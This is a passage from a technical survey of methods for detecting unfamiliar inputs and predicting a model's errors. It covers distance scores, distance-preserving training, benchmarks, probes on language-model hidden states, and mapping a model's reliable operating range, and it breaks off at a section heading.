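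The tested scores stayed below this ceiling, largely because they included directions that don't help separate the two groups. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average across four ImageNet models. However, the researchers needed the unfamiliar images to choose those directions. In one vision transformer, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting textures and wildlife.

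### Earlier layers, raw pixels and second encoders

Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so two inputs that differ at one layer must also differ at every earlier one. Scoring an earlier layer can therefore avoid a late collapse, which is probably why combining all layers helped Mahalanobis distance detect house numbers.

Measuring distance at an early layer helps less with the vanished pedestrian. That layer may give the frame a different vector from one of the same road without the person, but small pedestrians are common in driving data, so neither vector is unusual and a distance score would be low for both. Using the difference requires something trained to recognise pedestrians, such as a probe fitted to labelled examples.

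Two different frames always differ in their raw pixels, and a generative model can estimate how probable each frame is. Li and colleagues argue that this probability is the wrong quantity for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a normal distribution centred at 0, unfamiliar ones come from a normal distribution centred at 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns 2 and −2 the same probability, although 2 is much more likely to be unfamiliar, and its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far below zero would rank larger numbers as more unusual and reach an AUROC of 0.92.

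The problem also occurs with real images. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, using its error at removing noise as the score. The score failed badly at detecting photographs of textures, which the model could often reconstruct accurately without having trained on them.

A second encoder trained on a different task may keep distinctions that the first one loses. One trained on both cats and dogs would probably have separated the dogs in the experiment above. For the pedestrian, comparing two models' answers is more promising than measuring distance in their combined vectors, because a disagreement can be a warning even when the frame is ordinary. But the second model adds computing time and may make the same mistake, especially if the camera did not capture enough detail.

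### Training a network to preserve distances

Another approach is to prevent collapse during training. This usually means trying to limit both how much a network can shrink the distance between two inputs and how much it can stretch it, as Valentin also requires. The limit on shrinking keeps different inputs apart, and the limit on stretching stops small changes to the input from having huge effects. Three well-known methods do this in different ways.

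DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), which van Amersfoort and others proposed in 2020, replaces the softmax with a centre e_c for each class. The confidence in class c is exp(−‖W_c h − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)), where W_c is a learned matrix, n is the number of entries in e_c and σ sets the scale. Confidence therefore approaches zero far from every centre. A penalty during training pushes the gradient of the summed confidences with respect to the input towards a length of 1, so that the output changes when the input does. With a single network, DUQ roughly matched an ensemble of five at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. The penalty adds computation to each training step, and the separate matrix for each class makes the method hard to use with many classes.

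SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), which Liu and others also proposed in 2020, limits how far each layer's weights can stretch a vector. It relies on residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. If g stretches distances by at most a factor α below 1, the block cannot shrink any distance to less than 1 − α times its original size. SNGP also replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. It was competitive with ensembles on image classifiers and on BERT, with only one network.

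The guarantee weakens with depth. If α is 0.5, twelve blocks together can shrink a distance to 1/4,096 of its original size. Researchers also often allow more stretching than the theory permits, because a tight limit restricts what the network can learn.

DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty), from Mukhoti and others in 2021, keeps the residual blocks and the limit on stretching but uses an ordinary softmax. After training, it fits a normal distribution to each class's vectors and treats low density as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. It outperformed DUQ and SNGP at recognising unfamiliar inputs and matched ensembles on several benchmarks, which suggests that the constrained representation matters more than a special output layer. However, DDU needs a separate covariance matrix for each class. With vectors of 640 numbers, each matrix has 205,120 distinct entries, which are hard to estimate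 for rare classes.

None of these methods guarantees that a distant pedestrian remains visible in the representation, because their limits apply to the distance between images' pixel values. Suppose a pedestrian on an empty road changes 300 pixels by 0.3 each, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a cloud darkens all 2.07 million pixels by 0.01. The Euclidean distance from the empty-road frame is 5.2 for the pedestrian and 14.4 for the cloud. A network could preserve both distances perfectly and still place the pedestrian frame closer to the empty-road frame than it places the cloudy one. Networks that compress millions of pixel values into a few thousand numbers also cannot preserve every distance.

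The main tests of these methods used image networks and BERT, so they are weak evidence about current language models, which are far larger. Applying the methods would also require changing how a model is trained. The theory does not transfer directly either, because Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021 that standard attention has no fixed upper limit on how much it can stretch distances between arbitrary inputs.

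### How much the network would have to change

Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022), in *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure how much a trained network would have to change to represent an input. Training normally uses the correct label to calculate how to adjust each weight. A new input has no label, so they use an artificial one that marks every class as correct. If ŷ_i is the predicted probability of class i and there are N classes, the loss is

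J = −(1/N) Σ ln ŷ_i

They compute the gradient of J with respect to each layer's weights, without updating the weights, and record its squared length. They hypothesize that unfamiliar inputs require larger changes to the weights.

Gradients can reveal some collapsed inputs, but only through earlier layers. If each probability comes from its own sigmoid, the gradient for class i in the output layer is (ŷ_i − 1)h/N. This depends only on the final vector h, so two inputs that share h have the same output-layer gradient. Gradients in earlier layers also depend on the values in those layers, which may still differ.

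In tests on CIFAR-10 images altered to cause errors, the gradient method reached an AUROC of 0.958 for one strong attack, compared with 0.760 for the best version of Mahalanobis distance. For a simpler attack, Mahalanobis distance did better, at nearly 1.000 compared with 0.935. But Lee and colleagues trained a small network to recognise the gradients of altered images, so their detector had already seen examples of each attack. The results are therefore a poor guide to performance on unknown kinds of input. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (Lee, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), a longer study, reports AUROC gains over earlier methods of up to 35.6 percent on corrupted images, but only up to 2.7 percent on OOD inputs.

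### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Li and colleagues object more broadly that neither distance nor confidence is the probability that an input came from a different distribution. This objection applies even when the model's representations have not collapsed. For example, ImageNet photographs that contain several kinds of object tend to receive low confidence although they are familiar. Output-based scores distinguished them from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

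Training a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar images improved detection in most of the tests. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered images of familiar classes, which the network should ideally have handled. Adding an "unknown" class worked only when the unfamiliar images in training resembled those in the test.

The objection shows that these scores have no general guarantee, but the results on NINCO showed that they can still be useful. It also leaves open whether detecting a different distribution is the right goal. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, BART, a language model, was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A check based on its confidence accepted about 95 percent of sentence pairs from a dataset of image captions. The task was the same, so many of BART's answers may have been correct, and a user would want those answers.

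*COOkeD* (2025) follows a common convention of counting familiar classes with a changed appearance as in-distribution, because a classifier should be able to handle them. This convention does not address whether the classifier does handle them, which anyone relying on the classifier needs to know. The score also may not show what has changed. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), detectors separated several kinds of unusual image from CIFAR-10, but the scores of the different kinds overlapped heavily.

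### Testing whether scores catch errors

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) tested scores by whether they caught a classifier's wrong answers. Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, covers six datasets with ordinary test images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and new classes. In the tests with new classes, every answer on a new class is wrong, and the benchmark leaves out errors on familiar images.

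The main measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). It ranks answers from most to least trusted, accepts them one at a time and averages the error rate among the accepted answers. With four answers and one error, the AURC is 0.06 if the error is the least trusted answer and 0.52 if it is the most trusted, so lower is better. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 for a vision transformer.

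| Test | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, ordinary test images | 86.1 | 188 |
| Tissue samples from another hospital | 62.5 | 95.1 |
| Everyday objects, new varieties | 105 | 159 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| House numbers, new digits | 147 | 124 |
| Wildlife, new classes | 267 | 360 |

Mahalanobis distance was worse than softmax confidence in every test with known classes, but better in most tests with new classes. No method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of tests. One of these baselines averages 50 predictions, each made with different units randomly switched off.

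Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make softmax confidence look worse than it is. Computers often round very high probabilities to exactly 1, which erases the ranking between them. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, using 64-bit instead of the usual 32-bit numbers raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.859 to 0.949. Some comparisons that favour distance-based scores may therefore partly reflect rounding.

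*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, argues that the AURC gives too much weight to a few very confident errors. It proposes a measure that divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all answers, including rejected ones. In the example with four answers, moving the error from last to first raises this measure from 0.06 to 0.25, while the AURC rises to 0.52. Switching to this measure changed the top three methods on five of six datasets. Confident errors are the main concern in silent degradation, but on CIFAR-10 the most confident ones often involved ambiguous or mislabelled images, so penalising them heavily can favour the wrong method.

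Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, retested 22 scores with the FD-Shifts procedure. Scores based on output probabilities were again best at catching errors on familiar data, but newer scores based on features often did better on unfamiliar images. In convolutional networks, their advantage grew as the images became less like the training data. In fine-tuned transformers, the leading scores often measured the part of a vector outside the main subspace, as ViM does. Normalised Mahalanobis distance usually beat the plain version but was rarely among the leading scores.

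This suggests using confidence and distance together, with a separate threshold for each. Li, Sha and colleagues tested this in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026), using an ImageNet transformer and a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images. Adding Mahalanobis distance to softmax confidence reduced the AURC (again multiplied by 1,000) from 241 to 226 when the unfamiliar images resembled ImageNet, and from 98 to 77 when they differed more. GradNorm, a gradient score that doesn't require training a detector on unfamiliar inputs, did much worse on its own, with AURCs of 532 and 454.

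These gains are optimistic because the calculation picks the best thresholds on the test data, so adding a score can never make the result worse. In a fairer test, the researchers chose the thresholds on one unfamiliar dataset and applied them to another. Using both confidence and a feature-based score raised F1, which balances wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers, from 24.4 to 26.0 out of 100. The best thresholds in hindsight would have given 31.9.

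Adding distance can make error detection worse when all the inputs are familiar. In *ShiftGuard*, the AUROC on such inputs was 0.923 for softmax confidence alone and 0.881 for a combination of confidence, entropy and distance. The study trained only one network and used a distance that ignored correlations between features.

According to *OODBench* (2026), research has been moving from recognising new classes towards detecting failures. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) describes the newer goal as accepting correct answers even when familiar classes look different, and rejecting wrong answers and new classes. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not achieve this. Suppose a model answers 900 familiar inputs with 95 percent accuracy and 100 unfamiliar ones with 60 percent accuracy. Flagging exactly the unfamiliar inputs would catch 40 of the 85 errors and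 raise 60 false alarms. A real distance score would also make mistakes within each of the four groups:

| Input and answer | Number | Example | What a distance score does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, right | 855 | A nearby pedestrian, "Yes" | Usually accepts the answer, with some false alarms |
| Familiar, wrong | 45 | A distant pedestrian, "No" | Usually misses the error |
| Unfamiliar, right | 60 | A pedestrian in an odd costume, "Yes" | Raises a false alarm if the vector is outlying |
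| Unfamiliar, wrong | 40 | A mattress on the road, "The road is empty" | Catches the error if the vector is outlying, but misses it if the vector has collapsed |

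## Predicting errors from a language model's hidden states

A distance score accepts most wrong answers on familiar inputs because it is built without information about which answers were wrong. A probe is a small classifier that can learn to predict wrong answers from labeled examples. To train one, an engineer runs the model on questions with known answers, marks each reply right or wrong, and fits the classifier to predict the mark from the hidden states. Other probes predict answerability, which is whether the available information is enough to answer the question.

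### Building the probe

A linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where h is a hidden state, p is the predicted probability of an error, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. If w · h + b is 2, the probe predicts an error with a probability of 88 percent. If it is −2, the probability is 12 percent.

The engineer also has to choose which layer and token to read the hidden state from. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) tested three sizes of the language model Qwen3 on trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions. The best layer was usually between the middle and the end of the network, such as layer 25 of 36 in the 8-billion-parameter model.

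The choice of token also determines when the prediction is available. The last token of the prompt gives a prediction before the model starts to answer, which can save the computation of answering. But that prediction cannot reflect a mistake made halfway through the reply. After the answer, the probe can read a token near the end, an average over the whole reply, or only the words that state the answer. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) read the exact answer tokens, such as "Sydney" in a long sentence about Australia's capital, and detected errors better than existing methods did.

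Mrykhin and Malykh trained linear probes to predict errors from the hidden state at a token near the end of the answer, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.82. Inserting a few learned vectors into the model's input, without changing the model, raised the AUROC in eight of nine cases, including from 0.755 to 0.868 for the largest model on trivia. A weak score from a plain probe therefore does not mean that the model lacks information about whether its answer is wrong.

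### Signals that do not reach the answer

Several studies have found information in hidden states that the model's replies did not reflect. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model trained on hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated statistics, especially less common ones, more accurately than the language model did in its text.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the point at which such a signal fails to take effect. They gave ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, and compared two logits just before the answer began. One belonged to the likeliest word for opening a reply such as "I don't know", and the other to the likeliest word of any other kind. The difference is the margin:

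Δ = z_commit − z_abstain

For one unanswerable question, Δ was 3.25, so the abstaining word was about 4 percent as likely as the competing word. The margin favoured answering for an average of 27 percent of the unanswerable questions.

The margin is mostly a sum of contributions from the model's attention heads and feed-forward blocks. To find the important ones, Nguyen and colleagues scaled each component's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then also pushed all the gates towards open and, separately, towards closed. The components whose gates did not move as pushed formed the circuit, typically about 5 percent of the total. Components that favoured answering tended to be in earlier layers, and those that favoured abstaining often acted too late and too weakly to reverse the result.

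Strengthening the abstaining components up to threefold reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6 to 19.7 percent, but raised needless abstentions from 32.0 to 41.5 percent. Using the components to predict answerability worked better. A small network trained on their separate contributions reached an average AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.782 for the margin, and an accuracy of 81.4 percent, compared with 69.2 percent. Some of the accuracy gain may come from a better threshold, since the margin's was fixed at zero, but AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The study does not cover wrong answers to answerable questions.

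Vision-language models have a similar problem when a photo lacks the necessary evidence. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, built a set of 1,852 questions about ordinary photographs, half of them impossible to answer from the photo. Eight open models abstained on only 11.4 percent of the impossible questions when they had to answer directly. When they were asked whether the photo was sufficient, they correctly said no for 78.0 percent. For three closed models, the figures were 16.3 and 94.9 percent. But when asked about sufficiency, the open models also rejected 23 percent of the answerable questions, and the closed models rejected 32 percent.

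He and Chen then looked inside Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Using the prompt that asked whether the photo was sufficient, they computed the average vectors for answerable and impossible questions and took the line between them. At layer 31, position along this line also separated the two kinds of question when the model was answering directly, with an AUROC of 0.900. Their training method, Rep2Act, trains the model to state whether it will answer or abstain before it replies. On 300 test questions, it raised the share of correct decisions from 56.7 to 86.3 percent. But the yes-or-no prompt had already brought out much of the same signal without access to the hidden states, so how much the hidden states add to the output depends on the prompt used.

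### Agents that run commands

Agents act over several turns, so a probe has to predict whether the whole attempt will succeed. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested three coding models on tasks in Bash (a command line), SQL (a database language) and Python, with up to ten turns each. One method measures how far the hidden state moves between steps. The other averages the final-layer vectors at the end of each action, reduces the average to 64 numbers and applies a linear probe.

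The table compares the AUROCs of HTC, the stronger of two output baselines, with those of the better internal method. HTC tracks how the model's confidence changes during the attempt.

| Model | Bash | SQL | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.743 / 0.814 | 0.743 / 0.842 | 0.655 / 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.575 / 0.704 | 0.800 / 0.837 | 0.684 / 0.718 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.698 / 0.727 | 0.726 / 0.788 | 0.645 / 0.784 |

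An internal method also had the best Brier score in all nine settings. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so a prediction of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the attempt succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. Output methods still had the lowest calibration error in six settings.

Choosing the better of two internal methods in each setting slightly overstates their performance, although the probe on actions alone had a higher AUROC than HTC in eight of the nine settings. The larger problem is that both baselines summarise the model's confidence, and neither is a classifier trained on the text of the commands and error messages. A hidden state at the end of an action may simply encode that the last three commands failed, which anyone could read from the log.

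### A direction for correct answers

The clearest example of a weak competing method comes from Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*. For each of 50 multiple-choice questions, they took the hidden-state vector at the end of the correct answer and subtracted the average vector for the wrong answers. They averaged these differences and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction d. For a new question, they scored each option by d · h, where h is the vector at the end of that option, also scaled to length 1, and chose the option with the highest score.

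On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, this method answered 80 percent of questions correctly with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 48 percent for the output baseline. On TruthfulQA, where tempting answers are often false, it raised accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B from 28.7 to 80.4 percent. A direction in the hidden states seemed to encode far more knowledge than the models expressed in their answers.

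But the baseline was a poor measure of what the models could express. It scored each option separately, by appending it to the question and averaging the log-probabilities of the option's tokens. A true but unusually worded option can score lower than a false one that reads more naturally, and the options never appear together in the model's input.

A fairer baseline would list the options with letters, so that the model could compare them, and then use the probability of each letter to choose an answer. Armstrong and colleagues did not include one, so part of the gain may come from how they questioned the models rather than from knowledge that only the hidden states contained. The direction also did not help with answers a model wrote freely. On a set of trivia questions, using it to choose among five generated answers gave 35.3 percent correct, compared with 36.0 percent when the model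 picked the most likely word at each step. A perfect choice among the five would have given 46.7 percent. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the failure to the format of the written answers, which were longer and more varied than those used to find the direction.

The gains on TruthfulQA may have a different source. A model trained on ordinary text may favour a popular falsehood even when its hidden states distinguish it from the truth. In that case, the direction would be a real improvement. But the gains may also come from the labelled examples. A direction learned from science questions improved three small models by 5 to 13 points on TruthfulQA, while one learned from TruthfulQA itself improved them by 38 to 45. The second direction may reflect features that the test's correct answers share, such as cautious wording. Training an output-based classifier on the same 50 questions would show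 how much of the advantage comes from the labels.

### What hidden states add

Hidden states can predict errors less well than the output does and still improve a detector that uses both. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much a probe on the hidden states adds to an output baseline. The baseline combined classifiers trained on five kinds of information: the answer chosen, its format, its text, the prompt, and signals from generation such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. They then added the probe's prediction as one more input, keeping the labels and data splits the same.

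In one task, the models had to give the catalogue number of a cyberattack technique or software weakness, and an error meant giving a number that did not exist. The other task was multiple choice. The table gives AUROCs for detecting errors.

| Model and task | Output | Hidden states | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, catalogue numbers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, catalogue numbers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
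| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

On catalogue numbers, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.944 but added only 0.002 to the AUROC from the output alone. The same invented numbers can appear in both training and test data, and a classifier that saw only the numbers reached 0.983. On multiple choice, the hidden states added 0.029 and 0.060, and on their own they did slightly better than the whole output baseline.

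Even those gains depend on the baseline. Llama usually explained its choice, and including the full explanation in the baseline reduced its gain from 0.060 to 0.039. Removing the generation signals made the gains larger but the combined detector worse. A large gain can therefore reflect a weak baseline, though Llama's remaining gain of 0.039 is clearly above zero. On this evidence, hidden states can improve error detection, but sometimes by much less than their scores alone suggest.

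### What the question gives away

A probe's input is a vector computed from the question, so the probe may only be detecting that the question is hard. If a test mixes easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training, a probe can score well by detecting recent dates. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) therefore added obscure questions about earlier events and compared each probe with classifiers that were given only the question's words, length, subject and expected difficulty.

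For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was at most 3 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers at predicting correct answers, and on the obscure questions it was 2.5 points less accurate. It had a larger advantage in predicting whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly when it failed a question, at 7.4 points, or 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B, however, the correctness probe beat the question-only classifiers by 21 to 25 points on two sets of trivia questions. Kazei points out that Llama 3's training included a stage that taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and that the reports on the other two models describe nothing similar.

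Images can also reveal whether a question is answerable. He and Chen found that, in one earlier benchmark, a probe that saw only the question could tell with 90 percent accuracy whether it could be answered from the image. In another, whose makers had blanked out cells in tables, a probe that saw only the image was almost perfect on one type of question. For their own benchmark, they removed questions that such a probe could classify, which lowered its accuracy to 48 percent.

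Another check is to predict a model's errors from a different model's hidden states. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues found that probes on a model's own representations of questions predicted its correctness no better than probes on other models' representations. They suspect this is because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. *Grounding Probes* (2026) detects hallucinations from an observer model's hidden states without any access to the model that wrote the text. Comparing only responses of similar length reduced the AUROC from 0.894 to 0.881, so response length explained little of the result. Such a detector can be useful, but it does not show that the hidden states of the model that wrote the text contained a sign of the error that the model did not use.

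### Reading all the logits

Even when a probe finds the right answer on every question the model gets wrong, the model's output may contain the same information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) proves this with a small example. The correct class Z is 0 or 1, the hidden state is equal to Z, and the two logits are 0 and Z − 2.

| Correct class | Hidden state | Logits | Model's answer | Confidence |
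|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 and −2 | 0 | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 and −1 | 0 | 73% |

The model always answers 0. A probe on the hidden state is right every time, but so is a rule that uses the second logit. The confidence also differs between the two rows, so a threshold of 80 percent would flag every error. A fair comparison must compare the probe with a classifier that uses all the candidate logits, not just the top answer.

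Ravulapalli and Chadha ran this comparison on Pythia-1.4B, a small language model. The prompt listed six pairs of names and tasks, followed by distracting words, and the model had to recall which task belonged to one of the names. On 193 errors by the fully trained model, a classifier using the final hidden state recovered the right task 14.0 percent of the time, and one using the logits 18.1 percent. The difference in their prediction loss was too small to detect. The test gives no evidence that the last step discarded the answer, but with only 20 training examples per task, it could easily have missed a modest advantage.

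Nguyen and colleagues' margin uses only two of the vocabulary's logits. Part of their circuit's advantage may therefore come from information that a classifier on all the logits could also have found.

### Probes on unfamiliar inputs

Most of these tests used new questions of a kind the probe had already seen in training. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes and tested them on data increasingly different from their training data. They removed answers, starting with those predicted to be least reliable, and measured how good the remaining ones were. The score is 1 for the best possible order of removal and 0 for a random one. The table gives results for one of the most robust probes, on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

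| Probe's training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| A mix of other datasets, some with the same task | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset with the same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets with a different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset with a different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| None: the model's probability for its whole answer | 0.57 | −0.01 |

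On short answers, the plain probability, which needs no training, beat nearly every probe tested outside the dataset it was trained on. The one exception was a hybrid of a probe and an output score, which reached 0.59 in the mildest test. On long answers, neither approach did much better than chance on new data. Transfer looked better when another language model judged the answers, but performance still dropped.

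Other studies also found weak transfer across different kinds of task. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained linear probes on two datasets and tested them on a third, the AUROCs were 0.51 to 0.57. The direction that Armstrong and colleagues learned from science questions made three small models 11 to 27 points worse at choosing the natural ending of a passage. Kazei's Llama probe was an exception and kept about 81 percent of its advantage across three question sets, but the advantages of the Qwen and Gemma probes collapsed.

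Errors are harder to detect from hidden states when the answer or the input is long. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower in AUROC on long text than probes trained on long answers. On short text, the probes trained on long answers were behind by under 0.05, so training on long examples seems safer. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) detects hallucinations by comparing a new input's hidden state with stored examples. Detection was almost perfect up to 256 tokens. Between 257 and 1,000 tokens, it reached an AUROC of 0.853 after the researchers added longer examples to the store, and beyond 1,000 tokens the signal became diluted. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also reports that probes perform worse on long contexts and multi-turn conversations.

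Smaller changes do less damage. *Legible Failures* (2026) trained a probe once to detect mistakes in recalling pairs from a list. On unseen words, new distracting text or a different amount of interference, the probe still detected mistakes better than the model's own confidence did in all six models, by 0.10 on average. With two changes at once, it did better in five. Predictions of answerability also seem to transfer better than predictions of correctness. On two unseen question sets, Nguyen and colleagues' network made more accurate decisions than the margin in all 24 comparisons. Its average advantage was 6.9 points, compared with 12.2 on familiar datasets.

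When a probe fails on unfamiliar inputs, its output may not reveal the problem. The probe is a linear formula followed by a sigmoid, so if a new vector lowers w · h + b from −2 to −8, the predicted chance of an error falls from 12 percent to 0.03 percent, even if the change has nothing to do with errors. Hein and colleagues proved that whole networks can be overconfident in the same way.

### Unused or gone

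A probe that succeeds on new data shows that the information is present, but a failure has several possible explanations, one of which is that the information has changed form. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes still worked well when trained and tested on each dataset separately. The information was therefore still present after the change of dataset, but the old weights no longer decoded it correctly.

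Sometimes the input itself contains less information. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's score with a floor, which is what simple parts of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that anyone could predict from the full input. The useful quantity is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies, a task for which one can calculate both the floor and the ceiling of a probe's score. On unfamiliar data, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data were less informative, while the representation stayed as good as before. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe's score covered 78 percent of the distance between them before the change and 82 percent after it. For photographs,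 nobody can calculate the ceiling exactly, and an estimate from a weak reference model would be too low, which would make the representation look better than it is.

Probes may be unable to detect some wrong answers. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, describe a class of hallucinations whose hidden states largely overlap with those of factual answers, and standard detectors fail on them. They argue that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether the answer is true. Van Buuren's question about AFC may be an example, since the wrong answer, "Asian Football Confederation", is itself a well-learned fact.

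For the distant pedestrian, one could train one probe on near pedestrians and another on distant ones, then test both on new distant scenes. If only the second works, the encoder still represents the pedestrian, but in a form the first probe cannot detect. If neither works, the information may be gone, or a linear probe may be too simple to detect it. Repeating the test with a sharper image would show whether the missing detail had reached the model.

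## From scores to a map of input space

Training one probe on near pedestrians and another on distant ones divides the inputs by a single named property, distance. Dividing them by more properties, with more levels of each, produces a map of where a model works. The map is a table whose axes are properties such as distance and lighting. Each cell covers one combination of levels, such as pedestrians at 50 metres at night.

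### What a cell records

For each cell, an engineer records the model's accuracy, its mean confidence, a score for its representation and the number of samples. In this invented example, every cell has 200 scenes, half of them with a pedestrian, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50 percent. The representation score is the accuracy of a probe trained on other scenes to detect pedestrians.

| Cell | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Probe accuracy | Scenes |
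|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres, day | 99% | 98% | 99% | 200 |
| 10 metres, night | 70% | 93% | 97% | 200 |
| 50 metres, day | 55% | 95% | 56% | 200 |
| 50 metres, night | 52% | 58% | 53% | 200 |

The cell for 50 metres by day shows silent degradation, because the model's accuracy and the probe's accuracy are both close to chance while confidence is 95 percent. At 50 metres at night, the representation is just as poor, but the low confidence is a warning. At 10 metres at night, the probe still detects the pedestrian, so the information is in the representation, but the model doesn't use it.

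Distance from the reference data would be a poor substitute for the probe here, because it misses collapsed representations.

Mean confidence can also mislead. Suppose a model gives 90 right answers at 100 percent confidence and 10 wrong ones at 40 percent. Its accuracy is 90 percent and its mean confidence is 94 percent. A second model that gives all 100 answers at 94 percent confidence, 10 of them wrong, has the same accuracy and mean confidence, but its confidence is no lower when it is wrong. Adding the share of wrong answers whose confidence is above the system's threshold can reveal this difference.

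### Sweeping one property

The most direct way to fill a row of the map is to vary one property and hold the others fixed, as Theodoridis and colleagues did when they moved a simulated pedestrian from 5 to 50 metres. The engineer then fits a curve to the results. Suppose the chance of detecting a pedestrian at d metres is

p(d) = 1 / (1 + e^((d − 40)/5))

The curve crosses 50 percent at 40 metres, 90 percent at 29 metres and 95 percent at about 25 metres. The distance to report is the one where the curve crosses the accuracy the system needs, because a detector described as working "up to 40 metres" would miss half the pedestrians at that distance.

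The crossing point also needs an interval. The bootstrap is a common method. It draws a new set of scenes at random from the tested ones, allowing repeats, and refits the curve. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the crossing points form the interval. The bootstrap should draw whole scenes rather than single frames, because neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical and drawing them separately would make the interval too narrow.

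Sweeps are easiest in a simulator because properties tend to change together in real photographs. If most distant pedestrians in a dataset were photographed on motorways, a drop in accuracy could come from the distance or the motorway.

### The cost of 10,000 cells

A model with a true error rate of 5 percent in a cell would get n independent samples all right with probability 0.95^n. This is 5.1 percent for 58 samples and 4.8 percent for 59. So 59 samples without an error show, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below 5 percent. A test that tolerates one error needs 93 samples.

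Four properties at ten levels each make 10,000 cells, which require 590,000 samples at 59 per cell. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) ran 30,000 simulated robot trials in under 14 hours on one graphics card. At that pace, 590,000 trials would take about 11 days. Photographs taken and labeled by hand would take far longer. Video doesn't help much, because 59 consecutive frames last only two seconds and are hardly independent.

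Even this budget leaves some bad cells on the map. If all 10,000 cells had an error rate of 5 percent, about 485 would pass by luck. Being 95 percent confident about every cell at once takes 238 error-free samples per cell, or 2.38 million in total. The test can also reject good cells, since a cell with a true error rate of 2 percent has a 70 percent chance of producing at least one error in 59 samples.

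Finding bad cells takes far fewer samples than certifying good ones. If the model is wrong half the time in a cell, five samples will include at least one error 97 percent of the time. Sampling every cell five times takes 50,000 samples, and the engineer can use the rest of the sample budget in the cells where errors appeared.

### Borrowing from neighbouring cells

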